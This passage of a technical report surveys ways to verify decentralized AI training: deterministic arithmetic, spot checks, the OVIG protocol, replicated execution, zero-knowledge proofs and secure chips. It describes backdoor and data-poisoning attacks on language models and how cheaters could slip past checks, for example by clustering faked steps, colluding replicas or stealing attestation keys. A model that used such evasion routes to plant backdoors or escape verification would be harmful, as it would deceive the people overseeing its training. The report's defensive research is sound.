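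Different models of graphics chip split long sums among thousands of parallel threads in different ways, which can change the result. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes of mismatches. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random-number generators also differ, even with the same seed. The "deterministic mode" in common training software makes results repeatable only on the same machine.

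If Dmitri and Clara were both honest but owned different chips, their hashes would probably differ from the first step onward, and the referee would have to blame one of them. Proof-of-learning accepted differences within a fixed tolerance, and forgers exploited that tolerance. Several newer methods remove the differences instead.

### Making the results identical

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Results from different chips differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually makes them match. It fails for values near a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

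Each entry in the rounding log has one of three values (down, up or ignore), and five entries fit in a byte because 3^5 = 243 is less than 256. Even with this packing, the log for a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights took about 20 megabytes per step, or 20 terabytes for a million steps. The auditor needed only about 21 entries per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. A dishonest trainer could choose rounding directions that suit it, but this only lets it pick among models that honest training on the same data could have produced.

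Gensyn, the startup behind *Verde*, wrote a software library named RepOps that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps computes many of these sums at once but adds the terms of each in sequence, which leaves some of the chip's capacity idle. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer than usual on an NVIDIA A100 and 374% longer on a smaller T4.

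Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, used an extended version for all 80,957 training steps of OPEN-1B. Ordinary software on the same 48 H100s was 5.2 times as fast, or 6.7 times as fast counting the time spent hashing after every step. Because of this slowdown, they could train on only a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. OPEN-1B averages 50.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

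Anyone can repeat a step on a single computer. Based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight H100s, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and about 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. They want volunteers to share the work. But if volunteers picked steps at random, 80,957 checks, as many as there are steps, would leave about 37% of the steps unchecked, so someone would have to assign them.

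**Avoiding rounding.** A fixed order isn't enough for the 4-bit numbers that the newest chips use to save time and memory, because manufacturers round the intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses exact sums instead. If every term is a whole multiple of the same small unit, and the sizes of the terms add up to less than 2^24 units (about 16.8 million), an ordinary 32-bit number can hold every partial total exactly, so the order makes no difference. In the paper's training runs, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication results met this condition. *CertiSum* keeps the chip's own result where a quick test confirms the condition, and otherwise uses a slower exact method.

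| Method | Largest model tested | Chips covered | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | 117 million weights | Three NVIDIA types | 20–40% |
| Fixed order (*Verde*) | 8 billion, fine-tuning | NVIDIA | 126% |
| Fixed order (OPEN-1B) | 1.6 billion, full run | NVIDIA, Apple, ordinary processors | 420–580% |
| Exact sums (*CertiSum*) | 14 billion, short runs | AMD and NVIDIA | 12–77% |

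The percentages are not strictly comparable, because those for *CertiSum* are relative to ordinary 4-bit training, which is faster than the 16-bit baseline used for OPEN-1B. *CertiSum* still looks like the most practical of these methods for large models, but Rhyner and colleagues demonstrated identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips for only 200 steps, with a model of 8 billion weights. Many contributors' graphics cards also lack hardware for 4-bit training.

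A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), mentions a more radical option: calculating with whole numbers throughout, which changes the arithmetic of the model itself. *TAO* (2025) instead tolerates small differences but judges them one operation at a time. This method could settle training disputes by searching first for the disputed step and then for the disputed operation within it. However, new chips or software may produce differences that exceed the limits measured earlier, causing disputes between honest parties.

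### The odds of a spot check

A verifier doesn't have to wait for a complaint. It can repeat a random sample of steps in every run. If it checks each step with probability p, one faked step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k faked steps escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Faked steps | 1% of steps checked | 10% of steps checked |
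|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A free-rider who skips 1% of a million steps has to fake 10,000 steps, and checking 1% of the run will almost certainly catch at least one. A saboteur may need to fake only one step, and to catch it with 95% probability, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run. The formula also assumes that checking a faked step always reveals the fake and that the cheater can't predict which steps the verifier will choose.

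### OVIG

In OVIG, the gradient-comparing protocol from Su and colleagues, the trainer saves its weights at regular intervals and, after finishing, publishes a hash that fixes all of these checkpoints. A public random number then selects which intervals to check, so the trainer can't predict them. A committee decides by majority whether the selected intervals pass. Each member repeats them, calculates the gradient at its own endpoint and at the trainer's, and checks that the differences stay within limits measured on honest runs.

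Because the protocol tolerates rounding differences, trainers can use ordinary, fast software. Saving steps less often also reduces storage. For a million-step run that trained about 25 million of the weights in Qwen3-4B, saving every 2,000th step instead of every step would cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating in 16 bits instead of the declared 32, and altering part of the input. OVIG caught every case, even though the researchers had tripled the limits to avoid false alarms. In single-step tests, the differences were typically between 700 and 2.4 million times the limit.

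Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who pushed each update toward wrong answers on 100 chosen examples, as hard as the verification method allowed. On Qwen3-4B, the attack changed 86% of these answers when nobody checked, and it did just as well against a version of Choi and colleagues' data tests. The distance measure from proof-of-learning stopped the attack when verifiers checked single steps, but failed completely when they checked intervals of 2,000 steps. OVIG stopped it in both cases. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because the study used simplified versions of them.

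Standard tests of the finished model would probably have missed this attack. In a related experiment, the attacker changed all ten chosen answers, but Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

Long intervals make it easier for a check to miss faked steps that are close together, which these results don't capture. A million steps make only 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, so a 5% check covers 25 of them. If 300 faked steps were in 300 different intervals, the check would almost certainly catch some of them, but if all 300 were in the same interval, it would miss them 95% of the time.

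The committee is another weak point. If the organizers draw five members at random from a large pool in which 20% of people are corrupt, corrupt members will hold a majority about 6% of the time.

### How large a deposit?

Since spot checks miss some cheating, OVIG makes trainers pay a deposit that they lose if they fail a check. Let R be the payment for the job, L the deposit, q the chance that the checks catch a cheat, and η the chance that an honest trainer fails by mistake. Honest training costs C. Cheating costs less, C′, and may bring an extra benefit V, such as a bribe for planting a backdoor. The expected profits are

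$$\text{honest: } (1-\eta)R - \eta L - C, \qquad \text{cheating: } (1-q)(R+V) - qL - C'$$

If q is larger than η, honesty pays better when

$$L > \frac{(C - C') + (1-q)V}{q - \eta} - R$$

Suppose a job pays $120, cheating saves $50 and brings no other benefit, and checks catch 5% of cheats but also wrongly fail 0.5% of honest trainers. To deter cheating, the deposit has to exceed 50/0.045 − 120, or about $990. If the checks catch only 1% of cheats, it has to exceed $9,880. If they fail cheats no more often than honest trainers, no deposit works, because raising it costs honest trainers at least as much as it costs cheats.

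For the million-step job with 2,000-step intervals and a committee of five, Su and colleagues calculated these deposits:

| Intervals checked | Extra computing | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

The deposits equal about $24 divided by the share of intervals checked, plus the committee's costs, so they are sized for a cheater who stands to gain about $24. They also seem not to account for honest trainers failing checks by mistake. Su and colleagues recommend assuming a 0.5% rate of such failures, which would roughly double the deposit when 1% of intervals are checked.

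A free-rider can save at most the cost of honest training, which a coordinator can estimate, but a saboteur's benefit has no such limit. If a backdoor is worth $10,000 to the attacker in the $120 example, the deposit has to exceed $212,000, which no honest contributor would put up for a job that size. A saboteur can also keep q low by tampering with only one interval.

### Comparing independent replicas

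A client with little computing power can ask several companies to do the same work and check whether any result differs from the others. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), one company's server trains the whole model and returns its weights after every portion of, for example, 2,000 steps. Other companies' servers repeat a few randomly chosen portions, starting from the same weights.

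To compare the resulting models, the client then hides parts of sample images and records how each model's answers change. Honestly trained models react almost identically, while models with different backdoors differ from the honest ones and from each other. The client looks for the tightest cluster of similarities and uses a statistical test to decide which servers belong to it.

In 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method judged 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly accused one honest server. Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. The method also judged all five servers correctly in a test with BERT, a language model that sorted news articles into categories. But the comparison works only for models that choose among categories, and Jia, Wyllie and colleagues know of no equivalent for models that write text. Su and colleagues later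 adapted the idea to Qwen3-4B, and their attack still changed 64% of the chosen answers.

Replication is also expensive. If the client has n servers repeat m portions of k steps in a run of T steps, then

$$P(\text{a tampered step is checked}) = \frac{mk}{T}, \qquad \text{extra steps} = mk(n-1)$$

One of the image classifiers took about 90,000 steps to train. Checking five portions of 2,000 steps each with 16 servers would cover 11% of the run and add 150,000 steps, more than the original training. The client could use fewer servers, but the statistical test needs about six honest ones to be reliable. The odds of stopping a backdoor may be better than 11%, because later honest training can erase a backdoor that the attacker planted only once.

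The method relies on the servers being independent. Malicious servers that insert the same backdoor form a tight cluster of their own. The client still identified them when five of 15 servers colluded, but it could accuse the wrong side if there were as many colluders as honest servers. In an open project, one person could run several of the replicas under different names. Arun and colleagues warn that even honest trainers could suffer the same fault if they rent machines in the same data center.

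### What a challenger needs

Anyone who repeats a training step needs its data, and OVIG does not keep that data private during a check. Srivastava and colleagues add that the owner of a secret model would have to share its weights with the auditor.

Challengers also need hardware comparable to the contributor's. The referee in *Verde* can use a small computer only because both parties have already rerun the disputed part. Arun and colleagues hope that a program on a blockchain could be the referee, but Ethereum's programs have no built-in support for the fractional numbers that AI models use.

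At least one honest party has to be willing to check, and checking costs money. Suppose that repeating a run costs $100 and that a successful challenger receives a $1,000 deposit. Checking is then profitable only if more than one run in ten is dishonest. If cheating is rarer than that, challengers who care about profit stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again. A coordinator can avoid this by paying for a fixed number of random checks, whether or not they find cheating.

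Open runs also leave little time for a challenge. A round of Covenant-72B had 30 training steps, so a referee could find the disputed step with at most five questions. But a challenger with the same hardware as the contributor would need another 20 minutes to repeat the round, and by then everyone else would have trained on top of the disputed update. If the challenge succeeded, the coordinator would have to either leave the false update in the model or discard all the work done since. It could probably leave in one lazy contributor's update, but a suspected backdoor might justify discarding the later work.

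## Can cryptographic proofs or secure chips remove the need to trust contributors?

Checking training by rerunning a few steps exposes their data to whoever reruns them and leaves the other steps unchecked. Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution environments (TEEs) could in principle avoid both problems. A zero-knowledge proof lets a contributor convince others that it did the whole computation correctly without showing them the data or the weights. A TEE is a sealed area of a chip, and the chip certifies which program ran there. Proofs require very little trust but a great deal of computing. TEEs run at closer to normal speed, but everyone has to trust hardware that the contributor may own.

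### Turning a training step into equations

A contributor who wants to prove its training first commits to its data and starting weights. It then writes each training step as a set of constraints, equations that hold only if every calculation is right. Suppose a weight falls from 0.80 to 0.75 because its gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. In hundredths, the old weight w is 80, the gradient g is 50 and the new weight w′ is 75, and the constraint is

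$$10w' = 10w - g, \qquad 750 = 800 - 50$$

The example uses whole numbers because proof systems do. They calculate in a finite field, where numbers wrap around to zero at a large prime, like the hours on a clock. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every number by 2^16 and rounds it, so 0.1 becomes 6,554, which stands for 0.100006. A contributor has to train with the same rounded numbers, or the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the contributor's chip performed.

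Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes less work than calculating it. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This test is known as Freivalds' algorithm. For example, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix},\quad r = \begin{pmatrix}1\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

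both sides come to (34, 70). If the contributor had claimed 11 instead of 10 in C, the second side would be (34, 71). For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications and the test takes three million. A contributor who doesn't know r in advance can pass with a false C only by luck, and in a large field the odds are negligible. Sun and colleagues use a related method, sumcheck, which also tests random combinations but works on committed numbers that the verifier never sees.

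Some operations in a neural network are neither sums nor products. ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. To prove it, the contributor supplies two extra values for each input z: its size |z| and a sign s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then tie everything together:

$$z = |z|(2s-1), \qquad a = |z|\,s, \qquad g_z = g_a\,s$$

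Here, a is the output, g_a is the gradient that arrives from the next layer, and g_z is the gradient passed back. If z is −3, then |z| is 3 and s is 0, so the output is 0 and no gradient is passed back. The proof also has to show that |z| is not negative and that s is 0 or 1. Otherwise a cheater could enter −3 for |z| and 1 for s, and get an output of −3 instead of 0.

### How long does a proof take?

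Sun and colleagues tested their system on an image classifier with 10 million weights, using one NVIDIA A100 chip and 64 images per step. Proving the layers one after another took 49 seconds per step. Once the contributor has committed to the extra values for ReLU, the order of the layers no longer matters, so the contributor can prove many layers and steps together as one large calculation. With 16 or more steps in a group, the time fell to about 0.85 seconds per step. Training alone needs about 6 × 10^7 × 64, or 3.8 × 10^9 FLOP, per step, which an A100 can perform in under a millisecond, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long as the training, or more.

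The verifier's work also grows with the number of training steps. Jia and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 78,000 steps in the proof-of-learning experiments. At the best rates in *zkDL*, 0.19 seconds and 8.7 kilobytes per step, checking a run that long would take about four hours and involve about 680 megabytes of proofs and commitments.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem with a system named Kaizen. Each step's proof also shows that the previous step's proof was valid, so the latest proof covers the whole run. The proof stays the same size however long training lasts, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second. Producing it took the first version 22 minutes per step for a network with 10 million weights and 16 images per step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites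 a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. At that speed, 78,000 steps would take 2.2 years.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, ZKAudit first proves that committed data produced committed weights and later lets auditors ask questions about either. VeriLoRA proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

| System | Model | Weights | Proving time per step | Proof size |
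|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Simple image classifier | 10 million | 0.86 seconds | 8.7 kB per step, with commitments |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier | 10 million | 882 seconds | 1.63 MB for the whole run |
| *ZKAudit* | MobileNet v2 image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | 9 kB per step |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B language model, fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Not given |

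The times are not directly comparable, because the networks do different amounts of computing per weight. VGG-11 uses each weight many times on a single image, while the simple classifier in *zkDL* uses each weight once. VeriLoRA's model is far larger than the others, with 13 billion weights, but training changed only the small added part.

Fine-tuning proofs can also enforce rules about data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if a developer uses an example from outside the approved set, skips or reorders an update, changes a setting or exceeds a quota for some kind of data. The examples stay hidden, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure is usually revealed, because the verifier needs to know which computation the proof covers. Many companies treat that procedure as a trade secret.

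*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that existing cryptographic proof methods would multiply the computation needed to train frontier models by about 500,000. At that rate, a contributor to Covenant-72B would need about 19 years to prove a 20-minute training round on the same hardware.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving how a finished, committed model scores on text that an auditor chooses afterwards, instead of proving the training itself. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted. They estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, by adding up separately measured parts of the calculation. Such a proof would not show a coordinator who did the training or what data they used.

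A contributor could also prove a simple property of its update, such as that it applied centered clipping before masking the update. Proving that an update is short enough requires squaring each number in the update and adding the results. For 72 billion weights, that takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, roughly 35 million times fewer than the training in one Covenant-72B round. Such a proof looks feasible even with a large overhead. It would limit how far one contributor could move the model in a round, but not in which direction.

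### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the 500,000-fold estimate reflects how earlier systems work and isn't a basic limit. They propose to verify large training runs while slowing them by only 2–10%. The design has four main parts:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the data and the starting weights. The procedure itself stays private.
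2. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step.
3. A network tap that the auditor owns separately hashes the traffic between servers, so the developer can't invent records of a run that never happened.
4. The auditor picks steps and calculations to check. The developer reloads the saved weights, reruns those calculations, and proves in zero knowledge that the results follow from the committed inputs.

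The proofs in the last part cover the arithmetic that the chips actually performed, including their rounding. This rules out the shortcut of comparing A(Br) with Cr to check a matrix product, because the two add numbers in different orders and so round differently even when C is correct. The proof has to recompute individual entries instead, which takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Doing this for every entry in one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 5.5 × 10^18 constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that 1,024 graphics chips together can prove a billion constraints per second. At that rate, proving a single step would take 174 years.

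They therefore check a random sample of 4,605 entries from most matrix products, which brings a full step down to about seven hours. If a cheater had changed at least 1% of the entries in a product, the chance of finding a false one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{4605} \approx 1 - 10^{-20}$$

The sample is much less effective at catching small changes. One of these products has about 33.5 million entries, and if only one is false, the chance of finding it is 0.014%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that their security argument for changes below 1% is not a theorem and that someone still needs to work out how much damage such changes could do.

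Here too, the auditor would check only a sample of steps. Proving a full step costs about $14,000, so proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, for a model that cost $100 million to train. The plan is to prove ten full steps and make about 10,600 smaller checks, for $326,000. This amounts to a spot check that hides the developer's data and methods. A single tampered step has a 0.01% chance of being one of the ten, and each smaller check would cover only a fraction of a step.

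Most of the 2–10% slowdown comes from making the chips produce identical results each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part at 1.6–8.2% on eight H100s training a model with 7 billion weights. The slowdown in OPEN-1B was much larger, at fivefold, because Donaghy and colleagues wanted the same results on any chip. Here the developer only has to reproduce the results on its own type of chip, and the proof system imitates that chip's rounding. However, each type of chip needs its own hand-built rules, which would be inconvenient in an open run where contributors use whatever chips they have.

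The rest of the budget is an estimate, since nobody has built the system. No one has produced a proof of the backward half of training, which calculates the gradients, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of the plan and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it is impossible. They expect a first working version to take about 36 months. Chips also make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 during a run of this size, and a verifier can't easily tell them from tampering.

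The proposal is more convincing for compute thresholds. Each proof can carry a running total of the computation so far and fail if it exceeds a declared limit:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t) \le F_{\text{max}}$$

A developer could try to hide computation by training on more data than it declared. If it used α times as much, and the auditor checks the data of Q random steps, the chance of catching it is

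$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer who doubled the data, but it takes 49 to have the same chance of catching one who added 10%. The tap would also count the exchanges between servers, and extra steps would raise that count. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute would cost $15,000–25,000.

This doesn't help much against poisoning. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If someone slipped that share in beside the declared data, finding it with 99% probability would take nearly three million checks by the same formula.

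### Could many contributors use it?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system for one developer in one data center. Their list of 13 open problems includes training across several sites where different parties control different parts of the network. The taps are the main obstacle, because an auditor would have to install one at every contributor's home or office, and it would often capture very little. The chips in a Covenant-72B contributor's eight-chip server exchange data inside the machine, where a network tap can't capture it. Only the updates would leave the machine, and everyone could download those anyway.

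Contributors would also be slow to answer challenges. At the rate Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, eight chips would need up to 42 minutes to prove a single operation in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and 38 days to prove a full step. Covenant-72B was less than a fifth of that size, but its rounds lasted only 20 minutes. The coordinator would have to accept updates first and penalize contributors later, as with other optimistic methods.

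If proofs become much faster, they would suit open runs well. A contributor could keep its optimizer state and its buffer of unsent changes on its own machines and publish only their hashes, instead of sending hundreds of gigabytes to a verifier. If every round also came with a proof that it started from the state where the previous round ended, the contributor couldn't have tampered with that state earlier.

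### How a secure chip vouches for a program

A TEE takes a different approach: it tries to stop the owner of a computer from interfering with a program. Suppose the home-repair group requires one. Its coordinator publishes the training program, and Clara runs it on a processor with a TEE:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
2. It encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so Clara can't read or change the data, even with full control of the operating system.
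3. The coordinator sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement, using a key that its manufacturer has certified. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The coordinator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the published program. If they match, it sends Clara's share of the data through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

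If Ada changes her program to copy a neighbor's updates, its measurement will change and the coordinator will reject it. The random number stops her from replaying an old attestation. Boris can still feed the right program brochures, unless it hashes its input and refuses anything other than the manuals. An attested program can still contain mistakes, so someone has to read it carefully before trusting it.

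A TEE in the main processor isn't enough for training, because the graphics chip (GPU) does nearly all the computation and normally has no such protection. Confidential GPUs, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100, extend the protection to the GPU. The GPU has its own certified key and attests to its firmware, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. *OVIG* (Su et al.) describes trusted hardware as appealing for its efficiency, but warns that its guarantees depend on the chip isolating programs properly and not leaking information through side effects such as timing.

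Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that leaves the chip's sealed area and decrypting data that enters it. Calculations inside the area need neither. Training on several GPUs therefore adds the most overhead, since they exchange gradients or intermediate results at every step. DiLoCo and its descendants reduce the traffic between contributors (a Covenant-72B contributor sent only about 2 gigabytes every 20 minutes), but they don't reduce the traffic among the eight chips inside each contributor's machine. That traffic is also a problem for outside auditors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would like confidential GPUs to hash it continuously, but say that current ones lack both the interface and the speed.

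Consumer graphics cards generally lack these features, so Pluralis Research could not have required them in its 330-machine run, which used mostly consumer cards. The Covenant-72B run could have required them, since its contributors were asked for data-center chips, but it and INTELLECT-2 both relied on other checks.

### When the contributor owns the chip

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the TEEs in current processors, in some cases obtaining the keys that sign attestations. How much this matters depends on who has the machine. Companies mostly use TEEs to protect data on rented cloud servers. The likely attackers there are other customers or a dishonest employee working remotely, and the hardware is in a guarded building and belongs to a firm with a reputation to protect.

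In an open training run, a contributor who might cheat has the computer at home, can take it apart without supervision or a time limit, and may earn money by succeeding. Someone who steals the signing key from one machine can produce valid attestations for programs that never ran, and could use them to register enough nonexistent contributors to defeat robust aggregation. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft.

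Attestation also makes everyone depend on the chip's manufacturer. That may be acceptable for home repair, but it probably isn't for a treaty between rival countries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. They estimate that designing, certifying and installing chips specifically for verification would take six to ten years.

TEEs look more useful on machines that belong to neither the contributor nor the verifier, such as rented cloud servers, because a cheater would also have to get at the cloud company's hardware. A hospital that doesn't want a verifier to see its records could send them, encrypted, to a server whose TEE repeats a few of its training steps and reports only whether the results match the hospital's. A TEE on such a server could also ease the conflict between masking updates and filtering them. A program inside it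 could open each update, apply a rule such as the median and release only the result, and contributors could check from the attestation that the coordinator had applied the declared rule.

A small TEE on the contributor's own machine might still help a system such as *Training Witnesses*, which relies on an obfuscated program to protect its signing key. Moving the key into a TEE would make it harder to steal with software alone, but would not stop an owner who has the skills and equipment to attack the chip.

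| | Proof of every step | Proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | TEEs and confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others must trust | The cryptography and the proof software | The same, plus network taps and random sampling | The chip maker, the attested program and the chip's physical security |
| Extra cost | Roughly 1,000 to 500,000 times the training | 2–10% (estimate) | Mainly encrypting data that enters or leaves the chip |
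| Largest demonstrated scale | 10 million weights for full training steps, 13 billion for fine-tuning | Not built | On sale in data-center chips, but not used in Covenant-72B or INTELLECT-2 |
| Privacy | Hides data and weights, usually not the procedure | Hides data, weights and procedure | Hides data from the machine's owner while the seal holds |
| Use in open runs | No special chips needed, but far too slow | Poor, because every site needs a tap | Excludes most consumer cards and is weakest on contributors' own machines |

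### Harmful data passes too

Either method could show that Boris trained on the collection he committed to, but neither would detect dangerous advice in it, such as a forum post that recommends working on live wiring.

An auditor can ask questions about committed data without seeing it, as in *ZKAudit*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the data inside the proof, to show that it flags less than some fraction as harmful. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples n needed to estimate that fraction to within ε, with a probability δ of underestimating it by more:

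$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.1% and a 1% chance of error, n is about 2.3 million. This could show that a collection isn't full of harmful text, but the margin is about 600 times the share of poisoned data that gave Souly and colleagues' largest model a backdoor.

The classifier also has to detect the poisoned data, which would be hard with lists of numbers like those from which Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer in German.

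## Can anyone attest that a jointly trained model met safety requirements?

Proofs of training and secure chips can at best confirm that a run followed its declared procedure. A regulator, or a hospital that wants to use the model, usually cares more about whether the trained model is safe. Safety requirements can differ widely, and so does the evidence needed to show that a model meets them.

| Requirement | Evidence that could support it | Main gap in an open run |
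|---|---|---|
| Training stayed below a set amount of compute | Chip records, or the number of updates and the work behind each | Contributors can do more work than they report |
| Nobody trained on certain listed texts | Commitments to the data, and a check that each update came from it | A single unchecked update can bring the texts in |
| Contributors followed a prescribed recipe | Replayed steps or proofs of training | Checks usually cover only a sample of steps |
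| The model took named tests and got certain scores | A signed result that includes the model's hash | The scores cover only the questions asked |
| The model never behaves dangerously | No complete evidence exists, but tests and searches for backdoors reduce doubt | Nobody can try every prompt |

Good records could establish a model's compute, data, recipe and test scores, because these are facts about the past. But whether the model ever behaves dangerously depends on how it would respond to every possible prompt. Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so there are about 1.5 × 10^54 possible prompts of just ten tokens. Harack and colleagues count negative claims, such as "this model never behaves dangerously", among the special difficulties of verification because the burden of proof is lopsided. Any number of good answers would still leave the claim unproven, because one bad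 answer could disprove it.

Testing does set a limit on how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a model gave dangerous answers to 0.1% of prompts, the chance that it would pass 3,000 random tests is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 5\%$$

so a clean result makes a failure rate above 0.1% unlikely. But this holds only for prompts that resemble the test questions. The home-repair model could stay within its compute limit, use only approved manuals, follow the recipe and pass all 3,000 tests, and still recommend working on live wiring whenever a question mentions one particular brand of switch.

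### A chain of evidence for a run like Covenant-72B

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that leads all the way from the declared data to a tested model. For a run the size of *Covenant-72B*, it would need these links:

| Link | Number needed | What nobody can claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the starting weights and the data | One of each | Where the model started and which data was allowed |
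| A check on each accepted update | About 93,000 | That contributors used that data and followed the recipe |
| A check on each aggregation | About 5,500 | That the coordinator added the accepted updates and nothing else |
| A fingerprint (hash) of the final weights | One | That the training records and the tests describe the same model |
| Test results that include the fingerprint | One per test | Anything about how the model behaves |

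The number of updates is an estimate. Each contributor was supposed to train on about 11.8 million tokens per round, and the whole run used about 1.1 trillion:

$$\frac{1.1 \times 10^{12}}{11.8 \times 10^6} \approx 93{,}000$$

Dividing this by the average of 16.9 accepted updates gives the number of rounds.

Hashing the data would have been easy, because Covenant AI had already split it into files for contributors to download. An auditor can also check an aggregation without doing any training, by downloading the round's updates, repeating the scaling and averaging, and comparing the hash of the result with the published hash of the next weights. But at about 2 gigabytes each, the updates for the whole run total about 180 terabytes, which would take 34 days to download at 500 megabits per second. Someone would also have to save copies of the updates before contributors deleted them from their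 storage.

Checking the updates takes the most computing. Replaying even 1% of them would take one contributor's eight-chip machine about 13 days, and a single bad update would almost certainly go undetected. Gauntlet's loss tests need much less computing, but they show only whether an update lowered the model's loss. If validators tested as few contributors per round as in the earlier trial, most accepted updates were never tested this way.

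How much a gap matters depends on the requirement. If auditors verified every update except the 17 from one round, they could still state the compute total to within about 0.02%, assuming those contributors did roughly the usual amount of work. But those updates represent 200 million tokens of training that could have included any text, so the auditors could no longer say that listed texts were absent from the whole run, only from the other rounds.

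Covenant-72B also shows how training after the joint run can leave a gap in the record. Covenant AI made the chat version of the model by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens offline, without the contributors. This was about 1.3% as much data as the main run used, but it changed the weights and therefore the fingerprint. Even a perfect record of the joint run would not cover the model people talk to. The 13 benchmarks that Covenant AI reports for the chat model measure knowledge, reasoning, math and instruction-following, not safety.

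### Testing the finished model

A test needs only the last two links, the fingerprint and the result. It works the same way whether one company or 70 strangers trained the model, so decentralized training weakens this kind of evidence least.

If a model's weights are public, as Covenant-72B's are, anyone with enough hardware can repeat a public test instead of trusting whoever ran it first. Attestation becomes useful when something has to stay secret. The developer may not want to share the weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, since a developer who knows them can train the model on the answers.

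Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for this situation:

1. A TEE starts from a published program and attests to it.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can see what the other sent.
3. The TEE runs the tests and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
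4. The statement goes into a public log. Users can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on an ordinary processor, because the TEE they chose did not support graphics chips. It was very slow:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
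| Processor without TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip without TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that ratio is for the unprotected processor. Their figures show that the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. They also tested a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model, so a result for one version can't simply be applied to the other.

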